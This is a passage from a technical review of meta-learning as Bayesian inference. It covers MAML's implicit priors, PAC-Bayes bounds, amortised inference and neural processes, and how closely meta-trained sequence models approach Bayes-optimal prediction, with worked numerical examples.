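Taking more steps corresponds to a wider prior, so the starting point has less influence. The formula holds only when ac is below 1. At ac = 1, a single step lands on b and the prior is infinitely wide. If ac is between 1 and 2, gradient descent still converges, but an odd number of steps overshoots b, which no normal prior centred on η can reproduce.

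With several parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each principal direction of the curvature. Grant and colleagues take this general result from a 1996 theorem by Reginaldo Santos. They conclude that, for linear regression with squared error, MAML is exactly empirical Bayes with the most probable parameters as its point estimate. They also point out that training could replace the single step size with a learned matrix. The matrix would encode which parameters tend to change together across tasks, and so help set the covariance of the prior.

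The insects from the first section are an example. Three specimens averaged 14.3 cm, the variance within a species was 4, and the population of species had a mean of 10 cm and a variance of 9. The curvature is 3/4, so a single step of size 1.16 from 10 cm corresponds to a prior variance of 9. This step leads to 13.8 cm, the same estimate as Bayes' rule. MAML could also learn these settings from data. Finn and colleagues allow the step size to be learned along with the starting point, and with many species of three specimens each, the held-out squared error is lowest at this starting point and step size.

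### How far the equivalence holds

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020), a review, describes MAML's initial parameters as "constituting the learned prior". These parameters are at most the centre of the prior. Its width depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss, which varies with the task.

This dependence on the task is hard to reconcile with an ordinary prior, which is fixed before the task's data arrive. After five steps, the implied variance is 0.69 in a task with curvature 1 and 6.2 in a task with curvature 5. A Bayesian who used 0.69 for both would give the prior mean a weight of 22 per cent in the task with curvature 5, where gradient descent gives it 3 per cent. The problem is milder in linear regression, because the curvature depends on the inputs and not on the outputs to be predicted, whereas in a neural network it generally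 depends on both.

Sample size causes a related problem. Grant and colleagues write the MAML objective with the loss averaged over a task's examples, so the curvature for the insects doesn't depend on the number of specimens. A step tuned in training for three specimens therefore always moves 87 per cent of the way to the specimens' average, which is correct only when there are three. Bayes' rule would move 69 per cent of the way for one specimen and 96 per cent for twelve.

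The centre of the implied prior, which is MAML's starting point, can also be far from the typical task. In the example with steep and shallow tasks, the best values average 0.5, but MAML starts at 0.014.

MAML also omits part of the marginal likelihood. The probability of all of a task's data is the probability of the adaptation examples times the probability of the held-out examples given the adaptation examples. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) formulates MAML's objective as the second factor alone. Suppose a prior for the insects has the right mean but a variance of 900 instead of 9. With natural logarithms, this raises the expected log loss on the first three specimens by 1.74 in total, but on the fourth by only 0.016, because the first three specimens largely determine the prediction under either prior. Training only on the loss for the fourth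 specimen therefore gives very little information about how wide the prior should be. This matters only if the learned prior will be used for something other than predicting after three specimens.

A point estimate also carries no uncertainty. If we put 13.8 cm into the insect model as though it were the true mean, the forecast for the next specimen has a variance of 4. The posterior predictive distribution has the same centre but a variance of 5.2, because the mean is still uncertain after three specimens.

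Finally, a neural network's loss is not quadratic in its weights. Grant and colleagues say that early stopping then gives a mode of an "implicit posterior", though not necessarily the highest one. This is much weaker than the linear result, because for any point one can construct a posterior that peaks there. Later work on improving MAML keeps the normal prior as an approximation. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) derives it from a second-order approximation of the loss, and *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* (2026) likewise gives each task its own covariance matrix around the shared mean.

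### Can MAML transfer a chosen prior?

If MAML learns a prior, we might be able to choose a prior and train it into a network. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings made of one or more copies of AB. They sampled languages from a Bayesian model whose prior favours languages with short definitions, and used MAML to train a recurrent network on them. They tested the network on 56 languages that were not used in this training. The meta-trained network needed roughly as few examples as an earlier Bayesian learner, while the same network without meta-training needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute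 and a week.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubted that the preference for short definitions contributed to this success. They built a set of 5,000 languages and meta-trained some networks mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complex ones. The two groups did equally well. Networks meta-trained on only one language did at least as well, provided that the language required counting, such as one whose strings are some number of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's. If MAML copied the distribution of training languages, a network trained on a single language should have done poorly on the others.

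They think that meta-training instead builds useful mechanisms, such as counters, that are easy to find in later training. As evidence, they found that meta-training did not help a type of recurrent network that cannot count. But they did not look for a counter inside the networks that did benefit. They also assigned the symbols at random in each episode, so "one language" still meant many different tasks.

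*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a Bayesian prior belongs in the learning objective, whereas McCoy and Griffiths adapt their network with an ordinary loss and stop after 6 to 15 passes through the data. A Bayesian learner normally resists overfitting however long it runs, but when Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 languages, most visibly where few test strings also occurred in the training data.

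They also criticise the original score for covering only the 25 most frequent strings. On the language of n a's followed by n b's, a network adapted on 1,000 strings got a perfect score. It predicted the end of the string correctly up to n = 38, beyond its longest training string, which had n = 16. With 100,000 strings, it was correct only up to n = 45. The Bayesian learner found the rule itself, which works for every n.

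The overfitting is good evidence that these networks have no permanent prior, but it doesn't count against the early-stopping account, which predicts it. In the table above, the weight on the starting point falls from 0.59 after five steps to 0.12 after twenty, even in the shallow task, and with enough steps it vanishes. Well and colleagues give a better argument against that account, which is that MAML does not determine the right number of steps and that the proof covers linear regression, not recurrent networks learning languages.

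Much of the dispute comes from confusing two kinds of prior. Grant and colleagues derive a distribution over weights, centred on the initial weights, whereas McCoy and Griffiths wanted a distribution over languages. No theorem shows that the distribution over weights induces the intended distribution over languages when passed through the network, and the experiments of Goodale and colleagues suggest that it does not.

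Still, the starting weights can encode a great deal. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) studied transformers on tasks whose strings alternate between two tokens, such as 5 42 5 42. On a score from 0 to 1, MAML-trained networks reached 1.00 after a single update on 100 strings, while randomly initialised ones averaged 0.062 after five updates. Adding the adapted weights for the pair (1, 5) to those for (2, 6) and subtracting those for (2, 5) also gave a network that produced strings for (1, 6), a pair it had never trained on. This worked much less reliably when training started from random or conventionally pretrained weights.

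For a single plain gradient step, this arithmetic holds if the gradient at the starting point splits into a part that depends on A and a part that depends on B. Meta-training has then shaped the directions in which new data move the weights. In a linear model it could not do so, because the curvature is the same everywhere and a different starting point changes only the centre of the prior. In a network, moving the starting point changes the gradients and the curvature too, so "the mean of a normal prior" leaves out much of what MAML learns. (Whether transformers perform something like these gradient steps internally, with their weights fixed, is a separate question.)

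### Adding uncertainty

Grant and colleagues tried to improve on the point estimate with a method called LLAMA. It uses Laplace's approximation, which replaces each task's integral with the volume under a Gaussian function around the adapted weights. This adds a term to the objective that depends on how sharply the loss curves at those weights.

On *mini*ImageNet, an image benchmark in which each episode gives one labelled picture from each of five new classes, LLAMA classified 49.40 ± 1.83 per cent of test images correctly and MAML 48.70 ± 1.84 per cent. These are 95 per cent intervals over 600 episodes, so the difference of 0.7 points is well within the error. LLAMA took nine hours to train and MAML took five.

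Even a clear improvement from LLAMA would have only weakly supported the theory, because the method departs from it in two ways. LLAMA uses a fixed normal prior, since the prior implied by early stopping has no convenient form in a network. The derivation also gives the curvature term a coefficient of one half, but the experiments used an adjustable weight instead, which cross-validation set to one millionth.

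*Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) introduces PLATIPUS, a method that represents uncertainty in the starting point of gradient descent. It learns a mean and a variance for each initial weight, draws a starting point at random from that distribution and then runs gradient descent as usual. Repeating this gives different solutions to the same task. In a test with photographs of faces, the positive examples shared three attributes, such as wearing a hat, but the intended rule used only two of them, so each of the three possible pairs fitted the examples equally well.

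| Method | Accuracy | Rules found, out of 3 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| MAML with noise in the gradient | 84.3% | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS | 87.8% | 1.94 | 0.56 |

MAML always gives the same answer, so it can find only one rule. PLATIPUS found nearly two on average and had a clearly lower log loss, with little or no drop in accuracy. It still missed about one rule in three, and Finn, Xu and Levine admit that its variance estimate is crude because it does not adjust to how ambiguous a task is. *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (2019) also learns a mean and a standard deviation for each initial weight, but fits both to every new task.

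Kim and colleagues jointly update a set of networks, called particles, which move towards weights with high posterior probability while pushing one another apart. With one particle, their basic method is the same as MAML. In curve-fitting with few training tasks, using several particles gave a lower error than using the same number of independent MAML networks, which overfitted badly. On *mini*ImageNet, ten particles did slightly worse than five.

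Their method also shows how an initialisation falls short of a prior. The particles approach a posterior whose prior is an ordinary one centred on zero, and the knowledge from earlier tasks lies only in where the particles start. Kim and colleagues accept that unlimited particles and steps would dilute the effect of the start, so they regard full convergence as undesirable. Better inference therefore removes what the model learned from other tasks, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian model it would make the prior's influence more accurate.

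### Priors with guarantees

A separate branch of learning theory, known as PAC-Bayes, uses the word "prior" more loosely. Let P be a distribution over predictors chosen before seeing the data, and Q one chosen afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over samples of n examples, McAllester's bound holds for every Q at once:

true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, here taken from Q to P, and both errors are averages over predictors drawn from Q. Amit and Meir (2017) stress in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* that Q need not come from P by Bayes' rule. P does not have to be true either, and a poor choice of P only makes the bound less useful. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 100 allows a gap of 0.23 between true and training error, while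 a divergence of 10 allows 0.10.

A prior learned from other tasks can reduce this divergence. Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, proved the first bound of this kind for tasks drawn from Baxter's environment. They start with a distribution over priors and revise it using the observed tasks. Their bound has one penalty for uncertainty about the environment, which disappears as the number of tasks grows, and another for uncertainty within each task, which disappears only as the data per task grows. For example, three specimens from each of a million species would give a precise estimate of the population, but the mean of any one species would remain uncertain.

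In one application, they obtain ridge regression that pulls the weights towards a learned vector instead of towards zero. This vector acts much like MAML's starting point, but it stays in the objective, so longer optimisation does not remove its effect. Amit and Meir tightened the bound and turned it into a training objective for deep networks.

According to *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024), most of the bounds that followed apply only if all tasks use the same learning method and only its prior over models can be adjusted. That paper aims to remove this restriction, and *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) seeks guarantees that tighten faster as data accumulate. In practice, the training objective often contains terms that the formal bound does not. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification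 of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for instance, adds regularising terms.

### Explicit priors over weights

Some Bayesian successors of MAML also put the prior into the objective, which answers the main complaint of Well and colleagues. In 2019, Sachin Ravi and Alex Beatson proposed amortised Bayesian meta-learning, which keeps a normal distribution over each task's weights. For task j, it minimises

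−E[log p(Dⱼ | θⱼ)] + KL(q(θⱼ | Dⱼ) ‖ p(θⱼ | η))

together with a penalty on η itself. Here q is the approximate posterior for the task, and the expectation averages over weights drawn from it. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second keeps the posterior close to the shared prior. A few gradient steps still produce the task's distribution, but they now descend an objective that contains the prior. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) adapts this approach to large language models. It notes that amortisation keeps memory use from growing with the number of tasks.

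In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) address an old difficulty with Bayesian neural networks, which is that nobody knows how to express beliefs about a prediction problem as a distribution over weights. They learn that distribution from a collection of datasets and amortise the variational inference that produces each dataset's posterior. The learned distribution is a prior in the ordinary sense, which a researcher can sample from and study separately from the inference procedure. The method also moves away from MAML's reliance on gradient descent for each new task and towards networks that output the posterior directly.

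## How did networks come to learn the inference step as well as the prior?

Researchers first trained networks to do inference in models they had specified by hand, and later in models whose prior also had to be learned. When a network cannot match the posterior exactly, the approximation it learns depends on the training objective, because the two common objectives penalise different errors.

### Reusing earlier inferences

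MAML still runs an optimisation for every new task. Attempts to avoid this repetition began earlier, with fully specified models. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) starts from Bayesian networks, which describe how causes produce observations. Its algorithms learn distributions that run the other way, from observations to causes. Learning these distributions takes computation in advance, but sampling from them then quickly finds a likely explanation.

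Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked whether people do something similar. They called standard inference algorithms "memoryless" because answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Their subjects read about a hierarchy of officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5, and every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if not. An easy question was whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what two subordinates did. If both subordinates had defected, the probability that the officer had too is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. Subjects could reuse that answer for a harder question about the general.

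Among the 73 people who saw the easy question first, answers to it predicted answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. The 73 who saw the easy question second showed no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when they could reuse their answer to the easy one. These effects are modest and concern stored answers, whereas a trained network stores a rule that it can also apply to new data.

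Variational autoencoders, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, made such rules common in machine learning. A variational autoencoder generates an image x from hidden variables z. One network, the decoder, gives p(x | z), and a second, the recognition network, gives an approximate posterior q(z | x) for any image, usually a normal distribution.

*Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, by Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, extended amortisation to programs that make random choices. Any such program or scientific simulator can produce its own training data. Each run yields hidden values z and an output x, and a network can learn to infer z from x. The network's estimate can be used directly or as the starting point for a sampling method that corrects it.

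### Two directions of divergence

A recognition network usually trains on the variational bound L, also called the evidence lower bound. For any q,

log p(x) = L + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), where L = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)]

The divergence is never negative, so L never exceeds log p(x). If the model is fixed, raising L lowers the divergence from q to the true posterior.

Training on simulated pairs uses a different loss, −log q(z | x), averaged over pairs from the model. Among simulations that gave the same x, the values of z are samples from the posterior, just as the next flips after a given context were samples from the posterior predictive distribution. The earlier proof therefore applies with z in place of the next flip, and the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence from the posterior to q, KL(p(z | x) ‖ q(z | x)).

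Both objectives have the same optimum if q can equal the posterior, but otherwise their optima can be very different. Suppose a sensor measures the size of a quantity but not its sign, and the posterior is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5. Also suppose the network can output only one normal distribution.

| Network's output | KL(q ‖ p), variational bound | KL(p ‖ q), simulated pairs |
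|---|---|---|
| mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.69 | 15.3 |
| mean 0, standard deviation 2.06 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

The variational bound is higher for the narrow distribution (or its mirror image at −2). The bound averages over values drawn from q, so ignoring the other peak lowers it by only ln 2, or 0.69. A network trained this way therefore assigns nearly all its probability to one sign, although the sensor reading does not determine the sign. Training on simulated pairs favours the wide distribution, because half of the simulated values lie near −2, where the narrow distribution has almost no density, and each of them produces a huge loss. The wide distribution has exactly the posterior's mean and variance, but it puts 37 per cent of its probability between −1 and 1, where the posterior has 2 per cent.

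The variational bound requires a formula for p(x, z) but no true values of z, so it works on real data and can train the model along with the recognition network. Training on simulated pairs requires only a simulator to generate them, but it takes the simulator's prior as given.

### Encoding a whole dataset

In *Towards a Neural Statistician*, Edwards and Storkey (2016) extended the autoencoder from single images to datasets. Their network encodes each item separately, averages the codes and turns the average into a normal distribution over a hidden variable c, which describes the dataset. The model samples c once for the whole dataset, then samples further hidden variables for each item and predicts the items. It learns without labels. In one test, they trained it on 10,000 sets of 200 numbers, each set drawn from an exponential, normal, uniform or Laplace distribution. With only three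 numbers in c, the sets clustered by type of distribution, and within each cluster the mean and variance changed along perpendicular directions.

Averaging discards the number of items. Three heads in four flips and 300 in 400 have the same average code, but under a uniform prior the correct probabilities of heads on the next flip are 0.667 and 0.749. In their experiments with handwritten characters, Edwards and Storkey gave the network the number of items as an extra input, which let it adjust its uncertainty to the amount of data.

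Other methods predict labels for new inputs. Ravi and Beatson's amortised Bayesian meta-learning, described in the previous section, encodes a task's labelled examples as a distribution over network weights, then predicts using weights sampled from it. It shares less work across tasks than a recognition network does, because each task still needs its own gradient steps.

Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction*, replace those steps with a trained network. It encodes the examples D as a distribution q(ψ | D) over parameters specific to the task. The method samples ψ and predicts the labels of held-out examples, and training maximises

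log ∫ p(y | x, ψ) q(ψ | D) dψ

This objective has no penalty for departing from a prior over ψ. It depends on q only through q's forecasts, so q need not be close to any posterior. If q puts all its mass on one value, found by gradient descent, this is the MAML objective.

Computing the integral requires averaging over samples of ψ before taking the logarithm. Suppose q is evenly split between the 0.8 and 0.2 coins, and the next flip lands heads. The logarithm of the average probability is ln 0.5, or −0.69, while the average of the two logarithms is −0.92. An estimate from a single sample equals the second quantity on average, so it penalises the network for being unsure about the coin even when it should be.

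### Conditional neural processes

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, dispense with the hidden variable. For a context of n pairs, their network computes

r = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ), and then (μ, σ²) = g(x, r)

where h and g are trained networks. The context is encoded in r, nothing is sampled, and the prediction is a normal distribution for the output at each target input x. Training maximises the log probability of the outputs of many functions given random subsets of their points.

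The natural comparison for a conditional neural process is a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Exact prediction with a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, while a conditional neural process takes time that grows only linearly. On curves drawn from a Gaussian process, Garnelo and colleagues found that the network's forecasts were close to the exact ones but less smooth. Given one uninformative black pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, the network predicted the average of all digits, as a Bayesian would. But Garnelo and colleagues stress that the model does not implement Bayesian inference directly, and that its forecasts need not be consistent with any prior.

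One reason is that r has a fixed size. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026) proves that if r has d numbers, some different contexts of n examples must share the same r once n exceeds d divided by the combined dimensions of x and y. The curve experiments used 128 numbers with one input and one output, so this happens with 65 or more examples. Sharing the same r does no harm if the contexts should produce the same forecast. For instance, least-squares regression on k features needs only k(k + 3)/2 numbers from the data, so 128 are enough for 14 features.

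A more basic limitation concerns several targets at once. As *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) sets out in its definition of the model, the joint forecast is a product of separate ones:

p(y₁, …, y_m | C) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | xₜ, C)

Suppose a coin is drawn from a box in which half the coins land heads with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. Before any flip, the correct forecast of heads is 0.5 for each of the next two flips. Multiplying these forecasts gives two heads a probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.34 because both flips come from the same coin. Training can't correct this error, because each forecast is already right and multiplying them treats the flips as independent. Similarly, sampling each point of a curve separately produces a jagged line, even if every function in training was smooth.

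One remedy is to sample a single output, add it to the context and run the network again. For the coins, this gives two heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. But it takes a separate pass for every point, and unless the network's forecasts are exactly Bayesian, the result can depend on the order of the points.

### Sampling a whole function

Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, put a hidden variable back. Their encoder turns the context C into a normal distribution q(z | C). The model samples z once and predicts every target from that same z, so

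p(y₁, …, y_m | C) = ∫ q(z | C) ∏ₜ p(yₜ | xₜ, z) dz

The targets are independent given z, but uncertainty about z makes them dependent. If z identifies the coin, the probability of two heads is again 0.34. Each sample of z gives a whole function. The sampled curves differed widely with one context point and closely followed the true curve with 100.

This integral is intractable, so training uses a variational bound. With T for the target pairs, including their labels, the objective is

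E[log p(y_T | x_T, z)] − KL(q(z | C, T) ‖ q(z | C))

where z is drawn from q(z | C, T). As *Transformer Neural Processes* (2022) observes, this is a variational autoencoder for the target labels, conditioned on the context. The divergence pushes q(z | C) to cover whatever the missing labels might later reveal about the function.

An exact bound would use the true posterior p(z | C) instead of q(z | C), but nobody can compute that posterior. Rochussen and Fortuin object that the substitution is valid only if q is already exact, and early in training q is far from exact. They also cite evidence that this objective gives worse predictions than Gordon and colleagues' objective, which directly maximises the probability of the targets.

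### The amortisation gap

A recognition network must serve every dataset with one set of weights, so it may do worse on a particular dataset than an optimisation run for that dataset alone. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate this loss from the one due to a restricted family of distributions. Let q* be the best member of the family for a given x. Then

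log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which would remain even with unlimited computation per dataset, and the second is the amortisation gap. A network that outputs a normal distribution for the sensor above has an approximation gap of about 0.69 even if its output is the best possible.

To measure the amortisation gap, Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders on images, then discarded the recognition network's output. For each of up to 1,000 training images, they optimised a new mean and variance until the bound stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) separately by intensive sampling. These are the results for normal distributions with independent components, in nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

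| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (simplified photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the photographs, sharing the network accounts for more than two thirds of the total gap. A more flexible family reduced the approximation gap there to 1.60 but left an amortisation gap of 42.12. A larger recognition network lowered the amortisation gap on clothing somewhat, from 4.22 to 3.09. These measurements of the amortisation gap are fairly robust because they do not depend on log p(x), which is difficult to estimate. If anything, they are too low, since the new optimisation may also have missed the best q*.

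*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests narrowing the gap by starting from the network's output and refining it for each dataset, though this loses some of the speed. However, closing the gap on training data is not always desirable. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible recognition network can make the whole model overfit, so it restricts the network's flexibility.

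### A prior over weights with its own inference network

In most neural processes, the same weights encode the prior and carry out the inference. The Bayesian neural network process, which Rochussen and Fortuin presented at ICLR 2026, separates the two. Its hidden variable is the full set of weights of a small network. The prior is a normal distribution over those weights with a trainable mean and covariance, and separate inference networks produce the posterior.

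With the earlier weights fixed and normal noise, fitting the last layer is linear regression, and Bayes' rule has an exact solution much like the ridge formula. Earlier layers have no observed outputs to regress on, so for each of these layers an inference network maps every context pair to an artificial target and a noise level, which determines how strongly that target counts in the regression. The method solves the regression for the first layer, samples its weights, passes the inputs through them and continues with the next layer. The final sample is a complete network that can predict at any input. Because it uses the same sampled weights for every input, its predictions form a coherent function.

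Training maximises the log probability of the held-out targets plus the variational bound on the context. With unlimited tasks, this minimises three divergences together: from the true predictive distribution to the model's, from the true data distribution to the one that the prior implies, and from the approximate posterior to the exact one. The divergences for the forecasts and the posterior therefore run in opposite directions. In preliminary runs, neither part of the objective worked well alone. With only the variational bound, the model tended to stay close to the behaviour of its initial prior. With only the predictive term, either training became unstable or the model learned a prior that described the data very badly, as one would expect when the objective depends only on forecasts.

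The first of four experiments testing the method fixed the prior and measured the divergence from the approximate to the exact posterior on a single synthetic dataset of at most 42 points. After training on 50,000 similar datasets, the model approximated the posterior well, while a normal distribution with correlations between all the weights did very poorly. The exact posterior came from ten million samples of the prior, which is feasible only for a small network like this one, with two hidden layers of 20 units.

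The second experiment trained the prior too, using 100,000 datasets for each of several kinds of one-dimensional function, such as sawtooth waves, step functions and simulated heartbeats. Functions sampled from the learned priors looked almost the same as the real ones. This comparison was by eye, but it shows that a normal prior over weights can express quite intricate beliefs about functions.

Rochussen and Fortuin asked whether the inference method still matters when the prior is good. They compared six methods under a standard prior and a learned one, on 16 test datasets in each of four settings. One setting was rainfall around Switzerland, with about 7,300 maps from ten years of weather data and no context points inside the country at test time. Unlike the learned prior, the standard prior generated negative rainfall. The learned prior improved predictions in almost every case, but large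 differences between the inference methods remained, so a good prior does not make up for poor inference.

The last experiment used very few tasks. In one problem, the model learned to predict the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail, from only two datasets, one of 1,528 males and one of 1,307 females, and was tested on infants. In the other, it trained on ten groups of mouse bone marrow cells and was tested on another group. Because the prior has its own parameters, Rochussen and Fortuin could fix part of it at standard values and train the rest. Training 80 per cent of the prior worked best for the abalones and 50 per cent for the cells. The fully trainable version overfitted on the abalones, as did the other flexible neural processes. Rochussen and Fortuin compared the percentages on each problem's only test dataset, so it remains unclear how to choose the percentage in advance.

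The separation takes a lot of computation because exact regression in every layer requires inverting matrices that grow with the network's width, and the time for each inversion grows with the cube of that width. Rochussen and Fortuin therefore recommend the model for problems with few datasets and for studying Bayesian neural networks, but do not settle whether it is useful as a general-purpose predictor.

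## How close do sequence models trained across tasks come to the Bayesian optimum?

On problems where researchers can compute the Bayesian optimum, trained recurrent networks and transformers come very close to it. In the most precise measurements, the gap after a long context is a few thousandths of a bit per prediction. However, small networks miss some kinds of hidden structure, and networks match the optimum less reliably on data that was very rare in training.

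### Learning with fixed weights

In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell used gradient descent to train a recurrent network that could then learn new functions without any change to its weights. Researchers now call this memory-based meta-learning. Ortega and colleagues write such a network as a single function,

(π_t, m_t) = f(x_{t−1}, m_{t−1})

which takes the latest observation and the previous memory state, and returns a forecast and a new memory state. Every episode begins with the same initial state. Since f stays fixed after training, whatever the network learns about the current task has to be in m. A transformer has no separate state of this kind. It can look back at the whole context for every forecast, so the context serves as its memory.

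To forecast coin flips optimally, the memory needs the numbers of heads and tails but can forget the order of the flips. Under a uniform prior, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Remembering only the current forecast would not be enough. The forecast is 0.5 both before any flips and after 50 heads and 50 tails, but one more head should raise it to 0.667 in the first case and to only 0.505 in the second. Forgetting the order reduces the million or so possible sequences of 20 flips to 21 possible numbers of heads. The counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything relevant to the forecast.

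We can draw these counts as a grid, with heads along one axis and tails along the other. A head then a tail leads to the same point as a tail then a head. Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information over many steps, on 100,000 episodes of ten flips. When they plotted its memory states along the two directions of greatest variation, the states formed almost the same grid.

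*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model without memory cannot in general approach the Bayesian predictor. Its forecast can change from step to step but cannot depend on earlier data. For a box of coins with biases of 0.8 and 0.2, the Bayesian forecast approaches 0.8 in half the episodes and 0.2 in the other half. A memoryless model has to give the same forecast in both at any given step, so it is wrong by at least 0.3 in one of them, however large the network is.

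### Prediction and bandit tasks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared LSTMs with exact Bayesian solutions on fourteen tasks with episodes of 20 steps. In ten of the tasks, the network predicted coin flips, draws from three categories, or numbers from an exponential or normal distribution. The coin tasks used three different priors, including one under which the average coin lands heads one time in six. In all ten, a few running totals are a sufficient statistic. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Bayesian forecast to the network's at each step, summed it over each episode and averaged the sums over 500 episodes.

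The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payoffs and must balance trying the less familiar machine against playing the one that has paid better. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to extend the argument for prediction to such problems. One is to train the network to predict the choices of an expert who knows the payoffs. The network is not given this information, so log loss again leads it to average over the posterior. If the left machine is the better one with probability 0.7 given the results so far, the network chooses it 70 per cent of the time, which is called Thompson sampling. The network must make the choices itself during training, because the expert's choices would reveal which machine is better. The other way is to train directly on total reward. The best possible result is then the Bayes-optimal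 policy, which tries an unfamiliar machine only when the expected later gains outweigh any expected immediate loss.

Mikulik and colleagues trained their bandit players on reward. Several policies can be equally good, so they compared the players' rewards with the optimum rather than their individual choices. They computed the optimal choices from Gittins indices, which combine each machine's expected payoff with the value of learning more about it.

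Across ten training runs per task, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian solution. The runs differed early in training and then converged. Networks without recurrent memory, which received only a short window of recent observations, did much worse. Widening the window to the whole episode restored almost all the performance in some tasks, but in others performance levelled off.

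### Can one system simulate the other?

Two systems can make the same forecasts while storing different information in their internal states. To compare these states, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. System A simulates system B if a fixed rule translates every state of B into a state of A so that the two systems move through matching states and give the same outputs.

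A counter that stores the numbers of heads and tails can simulate a recorder that stores the full sequence of flips, because every sequence translates into one pair of counts. The reverse is not possible, because counts such as two heads and one tail could have come from any of three sequences and so have no single correct translation.

With trained networks, the translation can only be approximate. Mikulik and colleagues trained a second, small network on 500 episodes to translate states, and tested it on 500 others. They measured how well each translated state matched the real one, then put the translated state into the other system and compared the outputs.

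The Bayesian solutions simulated the trained LSTMs well, but the reverse simulation was not always accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs retain some details about the order of observations that the forecast does not need, because training does not favour the most compact memory.

The successful direction is weaker evidence than it seems. An untrained recurrent network with many units already tends to reach a different state for each history, so a translator could recover the counts from that state. Mikulik and colleagues found that the states of untrained networks translated well in the bandit tasks. If the counts are recoverable and the network's outputs are already Bayesian, the simulation will succeed whatever the network does internally. The opposite direction is more informative because it puts a state computed from the counts into the network and checks whether the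 network still works. Its partial failure may also have a technical cause, since the procedure replaced with its average value every part of the LSTM's state that the translation did not cover.

### Sources that switch without warning

In all these tasks, the source stays the same for the whole episode. Genewein and colleagues instead studied binary sequences made of segments, each with its own probability of a one. The boundaries between segments are unmarked, so a predictor must judge whether surprising data are due to chance or a new segment.

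Suppose that 90 of the first 100 results are ones and that three zeros follow. The prior in this study has the same effect as having already seen half a one and half a zero. If no switch has occurred, the forecast for another one is (90 + 0.5)/(103 + 1) = 0.87. If a switch occurred just before the three zeros, the forecast is (0 + 0.5)/(3 + 1) = 0.125. The three zeros are about 220 times as likely with the switch as without it. If a switch at that point had a prior probability of 1 per cent, and we ignore all other possible switches, its posterior probability is 0.69 and the combined forecast is about 0.36.

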